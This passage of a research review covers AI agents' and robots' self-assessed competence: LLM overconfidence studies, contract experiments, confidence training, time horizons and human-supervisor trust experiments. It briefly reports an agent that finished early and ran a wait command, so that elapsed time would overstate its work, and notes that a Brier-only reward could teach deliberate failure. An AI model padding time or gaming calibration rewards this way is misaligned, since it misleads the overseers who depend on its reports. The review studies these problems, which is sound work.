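| | After | 61% | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After a search for bugs | 47% | 0.26 | 0.64 |

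Every average prediction was too high. Even the best Brier score in the table, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always predicting 50%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the predictions for successful attempts were below 30%.

All three models ranked attempts by likely success slightly more accurately before the work than after it, although the later estimates drew on more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the later estimates too high. On one task, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting in the browser engine Chromium. The estimate rose to 82% once there was a tidy patch to review, but the patch failed.

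The evidence for this pattern is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the before-and-after differences is statistically significant. The three models were also tested on the same 100 tasks, so their results are not independent. The overconfidence is much more certain, because chance can't plausibly produce gaps of 34 points or more on 100 tasks.

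The researchers also asked for estimates when the worker had completed a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps:

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Confidence fell in successful and failed attempts alike, so a fall would have been a poor warning to a supervisor. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate fell on 97% of tasks, and it fell slightly further on those that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). By the last checkpoint, its average estimate was within ten points of the actual success rate, but its AUROC was 0.52, so stopping the attempts with the lowest estimates would have worked little better than stopping attempts at random. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though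 that figure is imprecise because there were only 22 successes.

### What a search for bugs changes

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the average prediction by 13 to 15 points and raised the cost of the judgement from 23 to 52 cents per task. The extra work sometimes clearly improved the prediction. For a one-line fix that failed, the ordinary judge had predicted an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting judge predicted 25% because it found that another part of the program would leave out the new field.

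But when most attempts fail, lower predictions improve calibration even if the judge has found no bugs. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the predictions fell on successful and failed attempts. For GPT-5.2-Codex they fell by 11 and 12 points, respectively, so the search lowered predictions overall but added no useful information. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the ordinary predictions to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for predictions made with the search for bugs. However, Platt scaling doesn't change how the predictions rank the attempts, so the ranking remained weak.

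For the other two models, predictions fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones. The average drops were 18 and 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 and 8 points for Claude Opus 4.5. A judge that was finding real bugs would produce this pattern, but the sample is small and chance could also produce it.

Agreement among the three models mostly reflected a shared bias, so it was a poor reason to trust their predictions. Before the work, their estimates of the chance of success all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and they were right on only 13% of those. When told to look for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

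*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence. It tested three ways of prompting agents for a confidence score, and all three produced averages above the success rate. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. That can't fully explain the overconfidence, since Kaddour's judges were just as overconfident before any code was written.

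### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

An inflated estimate of success does no harm if it doesn't affect what the agent chooses to do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models act on their estimates. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Generally more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but this was not true of the Llama or GPT models.

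In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine consecutive contracts, each for one Python task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, in which case it earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would have averaged 50 cents per contract offered. All earlier contracts and results stayed in the model's context, and the researchers told it that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

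OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made about zero profit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose even though its ranking of the tasks had not improved. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the gain came from a ranking that the model already had but had made too little use of while it accepted too many contracts. For example, a model that accepts 60% of the contracts it can fulfil and 40% of those it can't earns 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, or ten cents per contract offered.

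Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions were rational given the stated estimates. For each level of earnings $w$, they looked for a probability $p_T$ above which the model accepted and below which it declined, and such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. At the threshold, accepting and declining must be equally attractive. If $u$ is the value the model's choices place on a given level of earnings, then

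$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

Suppose a model with no earnings accepts only contracts with a stated chance of success above 70%. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $u(-1)=-0.7/0.3$, or about −2.3, so the model acts as if losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Their decision rule was reasonable, but their stated chances of success were too high. A model that requires a 70% chance will still accept a contract with a 50% chance if it states that chance as 80%.

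Claude Sonnet 3.5's results complicate this account because its acceptance rate fell sharply while its stated chance of success fell only slightly. The researchers interpret this as strong risk aversion, but it could also mean that the stated percentage doesn't fully express whatever drives the model's decisions, a possibility they acknowledge in general. If so, whether an agent accepts a risky job would be a better guide to its chance of success than the percentage it states.

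A later experiment, *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026), took reasoning that a model had already written about a question and added one sentence saying that it did or did not feel confident in its answer. The model then continued and either answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, models used the tool more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning that the model sought help on a question it had failed alone or answered one it had solved. Random changes would have been appropriate almost as often, with a median shortfall of two points. Confidence statements can therefore change an agent's decisions whether or not they are true, which makes their accuracy more important.

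### Warnings during long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models for a new estimate of their chance of success after every action on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o's overconfidence fell substantially. Models that reason at length before acting, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others.

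In Kaddour's study, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates moved the other way. A separate instance reviewed a partial record, with instructions that mentioned signs of confusion, whereas in Barkan's experiment the model doing the task assessed itself. The tasks and models also differed, so the cause is unclear, but whether confidence rises or falls evidently depends on more than how the work is going.

In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues looked for when an agent's confidence becomes informative. They tested five open-weight models (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) on questions that take many web searches to answer. The average AUROC of the models' stated confidence was about 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the final step. At the halfway point, measures computed from the probabilities of the generated words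 did no better than stated confidence.

The reason seems to be that agents often give up one line of search and start another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70%. That confidence applied only to the first search, which the agent soon abandoned to look for headmasters whose pupils won Nobel prizes. The agent found the answer only when it combined the clues in one search. On the hardest set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run.

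Li and colleagues consider a supervisor who intervenes whenever confidence is below 90%. Halfway through a run, this rule flags 96% of the runs that will fail, but only 64% of the runs it flags do fail. Since 62% of all runs fail, the supervisor would interrupt nearly every run. At the end, the rule flags 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flags have failed. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also produced more correct answers than making the agent reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps.

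Early confidence was more useful on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. Halfway through these tasks, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. The researchers say this is because commands change files and settings, so an agent can't abandon an approach as easily as it can abandon a web search.

The final AUROC of 0.85 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour's judges reached after the work was done. A likely reason is that an agent that has found a page matching every clue has good evidence for its answer, while a patch can look right and still fail a test the agent hasn't seen. Confidence was still poorly calibrated, averaging 65% at the end of a run, more than 25 percentage points above the success rate.

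An agent's internal activity can also be used to predict its success, as well as the number it states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) did this for three small models working on programming and database tasks. Their predictions were consistently better than ones based on the text the models generated. Internal activity similarly helped to predict failure in robots.

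### Stronger and weaker agents on the same tasks

Overconfident agents could still be useful if better agents gave higher estimates, because a person could use the estimates to choose between them. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) makes it possible to check this. It reports predictions from the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 and two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, on two sets of command-line tasks. Each model saw only the task description before making its predictions. The predictions in this table are approximate because they come from adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate.

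| Tasks | Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% |
| | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% |

On both sets, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded less often than Tmax-9B but gave higher predictions, so a person who chose between them by their predictions would pick the worse agent. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88% success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

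GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three, partly because it succeeded more often. A model that always reports 80% is overconfident by 38 percentage points if it succeeds 42% of the time, but by only 7 if it succeeds 73% of the time. Overconfidence can therefore shrink between model generations even if self-assessment doesn't improve. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have received by always reporting its 73% success rate.

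The larger model, GLM-5.2, had a clearer advantage in judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and had it pick the one most likely to have passed. Random picks passed 42% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B's own picks 54% and GLM-5.2's picks 65%. A perfect judge would have reached 85%. This supports having a stronger model check a weaker model's work rather than having the weaker model check its own.

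### Training confidence on real outcomes

The agents so far had no special training in forecasting. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained one. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, attempts each task several times in a simulated household described in text, and states its confidence at every step. If $Y$ is 1 for an attempt that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the main part of the reward for a step is

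$$Y+1-(c-Y)^2.$$

The last term is a Brier score. Used alone, it could teach an agent to fail predictably, like the robot that parks after reporting a 0% chance of success. The first term removes that incentive. An agent with a true chance $p$ of success that tries and reports $p$ expects a reward of $p+1-p(1-p)=1+p^2$, while one that fails on purpose and reports 0% gets 1. In the experiment, the success rate stayed at about 20%.

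Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara cautions that much of this drop came from learning the base rate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. Reporting 5.7% at every step would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

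Training also improved discrimination somewhat. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The share of the most confident tenth of these steps that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. However, the agent had become better at recognising difficult tasks, not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This is enough for deciding whether to delegate a task, but helps much less in deciding whether to interrupt an attempt. In a second environment, a text-based game, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task, though only in the early steps.

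### Estimates of running time

Agents sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (October 2026) asked three much newer agents how long they would take to complete 222 tasks, then timed them on separate runs without a time limit. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 6 for Sol and 10 for Astra. Forecasts were too high for 63% of tasks with Fable 5.1, 83% with Sol and 66% with Astra. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

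If the competency standard is a deadline, this error leads to disuse. A manager who needs a result within 10 minutes and gets a forecast of 15 minutes may do the work by hand, even though Sol typically finishes in 6.

When the researchers asked the agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs and Fable 5.1 in 4%. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, however, the agent appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait. A report that it had worked for the full hour would have matched the elapsed time but overstated how long it worked.

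Agents' estimates of how long their work had taken were close to the actual times when the record contained timestamps and other clues. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07, but by a factor of 5.4 after Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed those clues. The agents were mostly reading the time from a log. This suggests that developers may improve an agent's reports more by giving it better records of its work than by asking it to reflect harder.

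### Assessment from outside

A person can also rely on other people's tests of the agent instead of its own estimate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises such tests as a *time horizon*. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people rather than how long the agent runs. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks and tested models on the same ones.

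Few people would delegate work that has an even chance of failing. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in Kaddour's study, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its horizon for 80% success was 27 minutes. Someone with the dispatcher's 80% threshold would therefore delegate tasks less than a tenth as long as the better-known 50% horizon.

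A time horizon is calculated from an agent's actual successes and failures, so it can correct the agent's general overconfidence. But it gives the same chance of success for all tasks of a given length, so it can't show which of them the agent will fail. The agent's own estimates are somewhat useful for ranking tasks by likelihood of success but of little use for predicting its overall success rate, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

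Results from outside tests often don't carry over to new contexts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, and much real work is messier. Better tests are also expensive. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so METR has to build longer ones as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

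Even an accurate average success rate, measured from one attempt per task, can mislead someone who will use an agent repeatedly. In the tests by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 73% of its attempts on TBLite but solved 92% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, so its results on many tasks varied between attempts. One success on such a task is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Rare failures also add up when a person delegates the same job every day. If an agent fails 3% of the time, independently each time, it has only an 86% chance of completing five days without a failure.

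## Experiments that gave robots' competency reports to human supervisors

In a 2019 doctoral thesis, Brett Israelsen tested whether competency reports help supervisors make better decisions, using a simulation of the doughnut delivery. The 255 participants worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each saw 40 randomly generated delivery problems, with a map showing the customer and the starting points of the truck and the gang. They had to approve or cancel each run and could not steer the truck or change its plan.

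One group of participants saw the truck's outcome assessment, a second saw its solver quality score, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The scores were presented in words. According to Israelsen and colleagues, participants earned money for approved runs that reached the customer, and paid a heavy penalty for runs that ended in capture and a light one for each cancellation. Because approving every run was risky and cancelling every run earned nothing, participants had to tell likely deliveries from likely captures to do well.

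According to Israelsen and Ahmed, having either or both reports had a strong positive effect on total score, a weaker positive effect on stated trust and almost no effect on decision time. Israelsen and colleagues add that participants with both reports did significantly better than the other groups, completing more deliveries on average. Total score is a better measure than the number of deliveries, because someone who approves every run completes the most deliveries but also loses the most trucks.

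It is unclear why the solver report should help a person who can't give the truck more time to plan, since the outcome assessment already reflects any weakness in the plan. Perhaps each outcome label covers a range of chances of success, and the solver report helps the person tell better runs from worse ones within that range.

Participants who received both reports said they trusted the truck slightly more than the others did. Israelsen and colleagues take the small size of the increase as a good sign, because the delivery task was difficult and a large rise in trust would have suggested that the reports were merely reassuring people. But a small change in the average can't show that trust was well placed. Suppose a dispatcher without reports would rate their trust at 60 out of 100 on every run. With accurate reports, the rating might rise to 90 on easy runs and fall to 30 on hard ones.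 If easy and hard runs are equally common, the average stays at 60, as it would if the reports had no effect on trust, so a survey at the end of the study can't distinguish the two cases.

Part of the gain in score could also have come from general caution. If people without reports approved too many runs, anything that made them cancel more often would have raised their scores, even a report unrelated to the run. The study had no group that received random reports, which would have shown how much of the gain came from caution alone.

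### Driving the robot or letting it drive

Conlon and colleagues did include random reports in their 2022 experiment, which had 155 participants from the same website. Each participant supervised a simulated ground robot on a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide. They could drive it by hand, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time or abort the task. The task failed if the robot entered a crater, whether the participant or the robot was driving. Debris made the robot slip onto a neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself. The participant's map showed only the goal, the robot, its immediate surroundings and the squares it had already explored.

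Participants first read what each label meant, took a short quiz and practised with a robot that drove well. The researchers then assigned each participant either a robot that drove well or one that drove erratically, which chose about half of its moves at random. The robot's reports were either outcome assessments computed by simulation or labels drawn at random. Each participant did one group of four tasks with reports and another without. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of robot or report they had.

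Conlon and colleagues report that participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each move they drove by hand. A participant who aborted at once kept 2 points, while one who left everything to the robot kept 5 if it arrived and none if it failed. Leaving everything to the robot therefore earned more on average than aborting at once if the robot's chance of success was above 40%. Participants lost 3 points for driving 30 squares by hand, so a full manual crossing earned no more than an immediate abort.

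Participants failed less often and aborted more often with computed reports than with no reports. Conlon and colleagues measure the strength of this effect with Cramer's V, which ranges from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. They report a V of 0.22, but the chi-squared value printed beside it, 19.8 over 904 tasks, gives $\sqrt{19.8/904}$, or about 0.15. For two equal groups and two possible outcomes, 0.22 could mean that failures fell from 30% to 12%, and 0.15 that they fell from 30% to 17%. Either would be a useful improvement. The robot's driving had a larger effect, with a reported V of 0.35 between the good robot and the erratic one.

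The rise in aborts makes the fall in failures harder to interpret. An abort saves 2 points if the robot would have failed, but loses 3 if it would have arrived. A report that led supervisors to abort every task would eliminate failures and still be useless. Researchers could count how many aborts were justified by letting the robot finish each aborted task in simulation.

Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants aborted more often because they learned from the reports how difficult the task was. The robot planned its route using a model that included the craters and debris, while participants saw a mostly dark map. The reports therefore gave them information about the terrain as well as the robot. A plain warning such as "many craters ahead" might have worked just as well, but no group in the experiment received one.

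The computed reports also probably overstated what the erratic robot could do. The simulations behind them assumed that the robot always followed its policy, but the erratic robot did so for only half of its moves and picked one of four directions at random for the rest, so it made the planned move about 62% of the time. A label of "very good" described how the robot would have done if it had always followed the policy. Since the comparison of failures averages over both robots, reports that accounted for the random moves might have helped more.

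### Small changes in stated trust

After each group of tasks, participants rated the robot's reliability and capability in a questionnaire. Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. Judging from the test statistics, computed reports raised the capability rating by only about 0.1 standard deviations and the reliability rating by less. Neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25, respectively), although the paper's abstract reports "small increases in self-reported trust".

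The evidence for an increase is even weaker than those p-values suggest. Conlon and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check only for a rise. Two-tailed tests, which also check for a fall, would double both values. They also seem to have counted each questionnaire four times, once for each task it covered. If 155 people filled in two questionnaires each, there would be only about 310, but the trust tests have between about 600 and 1,150 degrees of freedom, which can't exceed the number of observations. Counting the same answers several times makes a result look more certain than it is. The effect of good driving is large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the effect of the reports was not significant even without one.

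Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was partly at fault. They had assumed that participants would consider both how well the robot drove and how well it judged itself, but participants may have thought only about the driving, which the reports did not improve.

### Who was in control, and what random reports changed

The researchers also measured reliance directly, by counting who made the moves. If the robot made $a_r$ moves in a task and the person made $a_p$, the *control proportion* is

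$$\frac{a_r-a_p}{a_r+a_p}.$$

The measure is 1 when the robot makes every move and −1 when the person does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, it is (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5.

Participants did more of the driving themselves after reports of "bad" or "very bad" than after "good" or "very good", both for the computed reports alone and for all reports together. This difference is the experiment's clearest evidence that people used the reports to decide when to rely on the robot. They still let it drive some of the time after the two worst labels, which Conlon and colleagues suggest may reflect a bias towards using automation. A simpler explanation is that every manual move cost participants money, so a robot with an even chance of success was still worth trusting with the whole task.

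Conlon and colleagues also saw a tendency to follow a report "regardless of its accuracy". When the reports were random, participants gave more control to a robot that reported "very good" than to one that reported "very bad". The strength of this tendency is uncertain because the statistical test pooled random reports with computed ones. The researchers also left random reports out of their tests on task outcomes and trust. The experiment therefore shows that a random report can change who drives, but it doesn't show whether such a report leads to more failures than no report at all.

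Participants had little chance to find out that a report was worthless, because they had just learned what the labels meant and saw only four of them. One failure after "very good" is weak evidence, since a robot whose label accurately reflects a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten. A supervisor who worked with the same robot for months could record the outcomes and notice that the labels didn't predict them.

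Control proportion has weaknesses as a measure of good judgement. It counts all moves equally, so a person who drives six of 40 moves scores 0.7 whether those six go around a crater or across open ground. Wandering by the robot also inflates the score. If an erratic robot needs 60 moves for a stretch that a good one covers in 30, and the person drives 10 moves in both cases, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.71 although the person relied on the robot no more. Someone who aborts the task after the robot has made five moves on its own gets a 1, the score for complete reliance, even though stopping the robot means the opposite.

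### Work with physical robots

Later the same year, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) described an online navigation study in which reports led to better performance, better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive and increased trust. The study's design closely resembles that of the earlier paper, which reported only a subset of its results. The two papers may therefore concern the same participants, so the second cannot safely be counted as a replication.

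Israelsen and colleagues cite *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* as having similar findings on real hardware, where successes and failures had visible physical consequences. The only supervisor in that study was one of the experimenters, so it provides no evidence on whether an independent supervisor would make better decisions with the reports.

*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, a project page by Nicholas Conlon, describes a later study in which 21 people worked with a live ground robot that predicted its competency before the mission and updated the prediction during it. Participants had other tasks to do at the same time, so the study could show whether the reports help people decide when the robot needs their attention, but the page gives no results.

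### A machine that asks for help

The delivery and navigation studies compared computed reports mainly with no reports. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared a good self-assessment with a poor one. Staff at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, worked with an image classifier to label photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each photograph, the machine displayed a message that it did or did not need assistance, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The person then saw the machine's label and its confidence, and rated their overall trust in the machine so far.

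Every participant worked with two classifiers, for 50 images each. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time and differed only in their method of self-assessment. One used the probability the network assigned to its chosen label, which is often high for wrong answers. The other used a second network trained to output 1 when the first network's label was correct and 0 otherwise. The comparison therefore isolates the quality of the self-assessment better than any other experiment here.

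The table gives the averages for the first round, which had eight participants. The machine labelled about 40 of every 50 images correctly and the rest wrongly.

| First round, per 50 images | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Needless takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

With the trained self-assessment, people stepped in on about 76% of the images the machine got wrong and 10% of those it got right. With the label probability, they stepped in on about 52% and 23%, respectively. The trained self-assessment therefore helped people judge when to rely on the machine, rather than just leading them to rely on it more.

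The trust ratings are harder to interpret. On average, people rated the classifier with the trained self-assessment about 34% higher, although both classifiers labelled images equally well. If people were rating their trust in the labels, they had no reason to rate the two differently, and the increase could be a step towards overtrust. If they were rating their trust in the whole machine, including its requests for help, the higher rating was justified. Warmsley and colleagues asked for one cumulative rating, so it isn't possible to tell whether people trusted the machine more on ships, which it labelled correctly 99% of the time, than on aeroplanes, which it labelled correctly only half the time. The researchers call the increase a by-product of calibration and say that they don't want to inflate trust for its own sake. Their data on reliance support that interpretation, but the ratings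 show only that trust was higher.

People may also have reacted to obvious mistakes made with high confidence. They saw the confidence score beside the label after every image, so they could notice when the classifier was, for example, 95% confident that a dog was a cat. Warmsley and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 2021 study by Ingram and colleagues, in which showing people the label probability did not raise trust, and they attribute their different result to better confidence scores. This is plausible, but their classifier also asked for help, which may have contributed.

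### Adapting to the person's trust

Warmsley and colleagues also wanted the machine to respond to the person's trust. In the first round, it asked for help whenever its confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. If it asked and the person declined, the threshold dropped by five percentage points. If it did not ask and the person took over, the threshold rose by five percentage points.

This rule makes the machine's requests match the person's behaviour more closely, whether or not the person is right. Someone who trusts the machine too much and ignores three requests in a row will lower the threshold to 35%. The machine will then make no request about a label in which it has only 40% confidence, when a warning is most needed. The participants could recognise the objects easily, so they seldom had reason to ignore a request that mattered. With images that are harder to recognise, such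 as X-rays or satellite images, the same rule could reinforce overtrust.

In the second round, which had another eight participants, a neural network predicted each person's current trust from the machine's accuracy, its confidence and how the person had responded to its requests. A second network used that prediction and the machine's confidence to estimate whether the person would help, and this estimate determined when the machine asked. Trust ratings were now about 52% higher with the trained self-assessment, and the other differences were in the same direction as in the first round. But both classifiers used the new networks, and the researchers did not test a machine that ignored the person's trust. The results therefore support better self-assessment but do not show whether predicting trust adds any benefit.

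All 16 participants were engineers and scientists with experience of AI. The researchers work for the same company and have applied for a patent on the system. Measuring eight people at a time can easily exaggerate an effect, so the 34% and the 52% are rough figures, but the direction of the results is credible because it was the same in both rounds.

### Why trust, reliance and team results can disagree

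Reports improved team results in all three main experiments, but trust ratings rose a little in one, not significantly in another and by a third or more in the last. These results need not conflict, because the measures concern different steps between a robot's estimate and the outcome of the task. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, distinguish four such steps:

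1. The robot assesses itself. Researchers can compare its predicted completion times with the actual ones.
2. The robot communicates the assessment. They can measure the message's length, clutter and delay.
3. The person interprets it. They can test how clearly and completely the person has understood it and what the person now expects.
4. The robot observes the person's response. Trust belongs here, alongside workload and stress, and so do interventions and progress on the task, each as a separate measure.

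Norton and colleagues expect each step to affect the next, so a failure at any step can spoil the result. They illustrate their metrics with a robot that collects bolts and screws in bins for a person who builds gearboxes. If the robot accurately reports a 90% chance of filling the next bin on time, the person may believe it and still fetch the screws by hand because the last bin is empty and the deadline is close. This takeover would not show distrust. The number of gearboxes per hour also depends on how fast the person builds them, which is unrelated to the report.

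The payments in the navigation experiment could likewise make reliance differ from trust. A participant who thought the robot had a 50% chance of success didn't trust it much, but earned more on average by letting it drive than by aborting. If a failure had lost the participant 50 points instead of 5, they would have aborted, even with the same opinion of the robot.

The same reliance can also lead to different team performance, as the image-labelling experiment illustrates. When shown the label probability, people took over on about 5 of the 10 images that the machine had wrong and 9 of the 40 that it had right. Nearly all the labels they typed were correct, so their help raised accuracy from the machine's 80% to 90%. Had they labelled only half of those images correctly, the same takeovers would have lowered it to about 76%. Team accuracy alone is therefore a misleading measure of reliance,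 because it would differ between these two cases even though people took over on the same images.

The experiments provide the least evidence about the third step, the person's understanding. The quiz in the navigation study could test whether participants knew the descriptions of the labels, but only the description of "fair" mentioned chances. Two people could therefore pass the quiz even if one took "good" to mean a 60% chance of success and the other a 90% chance. If a report fails to improve decisions, researchers need to know whether people misunderstood it, disbelieved it or had a good reason to act otherwise. To help find out, researchers could ask participants to estimate the robot's chance of success after each report, then score those estimates against the outcomes with the Brier score, as they do for robots.

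### What short, simulated tasks leave untested

The robots in the delivery and navigation studies had unusually good models. Israelsen and Ahmed held model quality at its ideal level, and the navigating robot planned with the true positions of the craters, so apart from the erratic driving, the reports rested on correct assumptions. The results therefore show that people can benefit from a computed report when the robot's model is right, but not what happens when a wrong model leads the robot to report high confidence. The random labels are a poor substitute for that case because they are as likely to be too low as too high, while a faulty model can err in the same direction every time, making its reports consistent and convincing.

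Participants also had little to lose. Five bonus points were worth a few cents to a crowd worker, whereas Conlon and colleagues had in mind operators whose mission could end if they lost the robot. Higher stakes might make people read the reports more carefully. They might also make people take over regardless of the reports, because supervisors often expect more blame for a failure they could have prevented than for time spent driving by hand.

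In all three studies, the participant's only job was to attend to the machine. In the delivery task, participants made one decision at a time and the task did not continue until they answered. In the labelling task, they looked at every image and could see what it showed, so the machine saved them hardly any effort. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous machines are most useful when they free people to do something else. A supervisor who is overseeing five robots and answering a radio may miss a label that a paid participant would read every time.

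Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that reports made before a task can go out of date on a longer mission, but their tasks were too short for this to happen. Longer work also gives people time to form habits, which are hard to observe in 40 decisions, eight crossings or 100 photographs.

Failures were common in these experiments, so participants had frequent reminders that the reports mattered. The image classifiers were wrong on one image in five. A robot ready for everyday use might fail once in 1,000 runs, and a person who supervised 40 of its runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no failure. A 40-run study can't show whether people still read the reports after watching hundreds of runs without a failure.

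## Experiments on overtrust

Accurate reports of a machine's competence can prevent overtrust only if people act on evidence that the machine is unreliable. To test whether they do, some researchers give people a reason to doubt a robot or an AI adviser, such as a visible failure, and watch whether they follow it anyway. Others show people an AI system's stated confidence, which may be misleading, and measure whether they learn to correct for it. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people followed a robot during a fire alarm minutes after it had lost its way, while in another, people learned within about nine minutes to discount an overconfident AI system.

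### A guide robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to find out whether people would follow a robot they had just seen fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

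Artificial smoke then filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights and white arms that pointed to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

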